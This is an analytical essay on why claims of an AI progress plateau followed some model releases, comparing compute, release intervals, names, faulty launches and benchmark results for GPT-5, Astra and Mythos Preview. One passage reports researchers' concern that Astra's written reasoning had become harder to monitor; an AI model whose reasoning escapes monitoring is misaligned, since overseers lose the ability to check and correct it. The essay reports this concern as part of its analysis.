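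Anthropic said it did not make Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". Sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and that its release had not caused a catastrophe.

Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* examines one of Anthropic's most striking results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best of ten attempts. A modest improvement was enough to turn a long series of failures into a first success, which was more newsworthy than the earlier progress. The reverse happened with GPT-5, whose predecessors had already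 achieved most of the firsts.

Short intervals between releases therefore can't cause plateau claims on their own. They may still contribute, because people can compare each release with a recent model.

### Names and faulty launches

GPT-5 came 16 weeks after o3 and scored 3 ECI points higher. GPT-5.1 came 14 weeks after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. If people reacted mainly to intervals or measured gains, GPT-5.1 should have had the worse reception. But the mood on Reddit became much worse after GPT-5 and improved after GPT-5.1.

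That result supports the name, the faulty launch and the removal of older models as explanations for GPT-5's reception, but it doesn't distinguish among them, because OpenAI avoided all three problems with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also had an easier starting point, since users were still annoyed about GPT-5.

Astra is harder to explain in this way. It had a new whole-number version, it followed GPT-5.6 by only eight weeks, and its launch went badly. Latent Space describes delays, a broken announcement page and paying customers angry that influencers got access first. OpenAI gave those customers extra usage for each day they waited. Independent results were mixed. Artificial Analysis's general index hardly moved, and one user guessed that Astra was only 5–10% better for ordinary purposes. Yet the announcement had 36 million views within about nine hours, and most of the serious criticism was about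 safety. Researchers worried especially that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

The faults in the two launches affected users differently. GPT-5's broken router gave users worse answers, so they could reasonably think the model itself was weak. Astra's problems mainly kept people waiting to use it, and they couldn't be disappointed by its answers before they had seen any.

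Astra could also do more that was visibly new. OpenAI reports that its score for transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 out of 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.84, and that its score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. The 99.9% that OpenAI reports on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles is less clear-cut, because the score depends on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 99.9% for a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and 62.7% for ARC Prize's standard set-up. The lower score is still about twice the 30.2% that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 5.

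Both launches fit the explanation that people claim a plateau when a heavily promoted model does nothing they haven't already seen. Subscribers had most of GPT-5's features before it launched. Astra offered more that was new, but its larger training run may be the reason, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on compute.

None of this accounts for the first wave of claims, which came from press reports about Orion in November 2024. Orion had not yet been released and had no version number, so neither its launch nor its name could have caused them. If timing mattered, it was because people had been waiting 20 months for a successor to GPT-4.

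### The case for a real slowdown

A sceptic can accept all the compute figures and still argue that the pause in training compute was a symptom of a slowdown, because companies stop buying more of something when it is no longer worth the price. On this view, the pause and the slowdown are not competing explanations. The sceptic can point to GPT-4.5, which took ten times as much compute as GPT-4 but did worse than a smaller model at programming. Grok 4 was the largest known training run, and Transformer reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

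Sceptics can also cite Wildeford's point that post-training helps most with the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks. Newport described the result as "incrementally better products" without further large leaps in ability.

Evidence on ordinary work gives this argument some support even in 2026. Latent Space reports that Astra scored about 80 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks. The scores use the Elo scale, so a gap that size means judges would prefer the older model's work about 61% of the time. But Astra gained about 80 points on AA-Briefcase, a similar test of longer projects, so the results together don't show a general decline.

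Rising costs also give the sceptics a good argument. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If it takes three or four times as much money each year to gain the same 14 points, returns on spending are diminishing even though the line on the chart is straight. Progress would then slow when investors or customers stopped paying for the increases.

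The claim that companies stopped scaling because they had lost faith in it is the weakest part of the case. The chip shortage is enough to explain why OpenAI did not attempt a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's by 2025, and the company returned to larger runs once it had the chips. According to Transformer, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, wrote that pre-training wasn't dead and was only on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

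Anthropic's results also suggest that making models larger still improves them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's comparison of two models with its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which leaked information describes as larger than the Opus models, was 5.8 points above the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it. The article says Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, perhaps because of a one-off increase in size. If so, the increase still added about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic credited human research without giving details, so better methods may explain part of the gain.

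### Lambert's middle position

Nathan Lambert rejected both the claims that AI progress had plateaued and the high hopes that GPT-5 had failed to meet. In Interconnects, he wrote that the model had been "set up to fail" because OpenAI wanted it both to show investors that AGI was near and to be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people to use. OpenAI prioritized the second aim.

Lambert forecast that "abilities will develop more slowly than products". He expected benchmark scores to rise a bit more slowly, without clearly stalling in the next 6 to 18 months, while companies turned existing abilities into more useful products. He expected more releases to resemble Claude 4, with small gains on benchmarks but large ones in practice. He also thought GPT-5 had badly weakened the argument that AI abilities were about to start growing exponentially.

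He was right that progress had not hit a wall. His expectation of slower benchmark gains has not held up so far, since 13 months after GPT-5, Epoch put Astra within the range of its existing trend. By then, some observers believed that products were advancing more slowly than models. Alberto complained that Astra's abilities were far ahead of anything people were doing with it.

Lambert's article had also allowed for this. He wrote that the industry was building untapped value faster than it was capturing it, which is hard to reconcile with abilities developing more slowly than products. The two statements are easier to reconcile if they describe different users' experiences. Someone with a free ChatGPT account mostly notices changes to the product, such as a simpler menu or a better default model, while a mathematician with access to Astra notices changes in ability.

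### What seven releases can show

Five possible causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the comparison above covers only seven releases. Only GPT-5 set off a wave of plateau claims, and it had almost every suspected cause at once. It came soon after o3, used less compute than GPT-4.5, had a new whole-number version name and suffered a faulty launch. Nobody can work out from this one case how much each cause contributed.

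The claims did not appear after Astra, which had a short release interval, a new whole version number and a troubled launch, so those three factors together are not always enough to produce them. The first wave of claims came without a new name or a launch, so neither is necessary. GPT-4.5 and o3 show that a model's reception does not simply follow its training compute.

These cases help much less in explaining why plateau claims became rarer in 2026, because any of several changes could have caused the decline. Training runs grew, models solved famous problems in mathematics, and Anthropic withheld a model because of what it could do. Some critics may also have become more careful after seeing large gains follow two earlier waves of plateau claims.

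A release in which compute and visible ability did not rise together would be a better test. OpenAI may provide one if it trains its next flagship on 400,000 chips. If that model used several times as much compute as Astra but had few visible new abilities, a third wave of plateau claims would show that growing compute does not prevent such claims.
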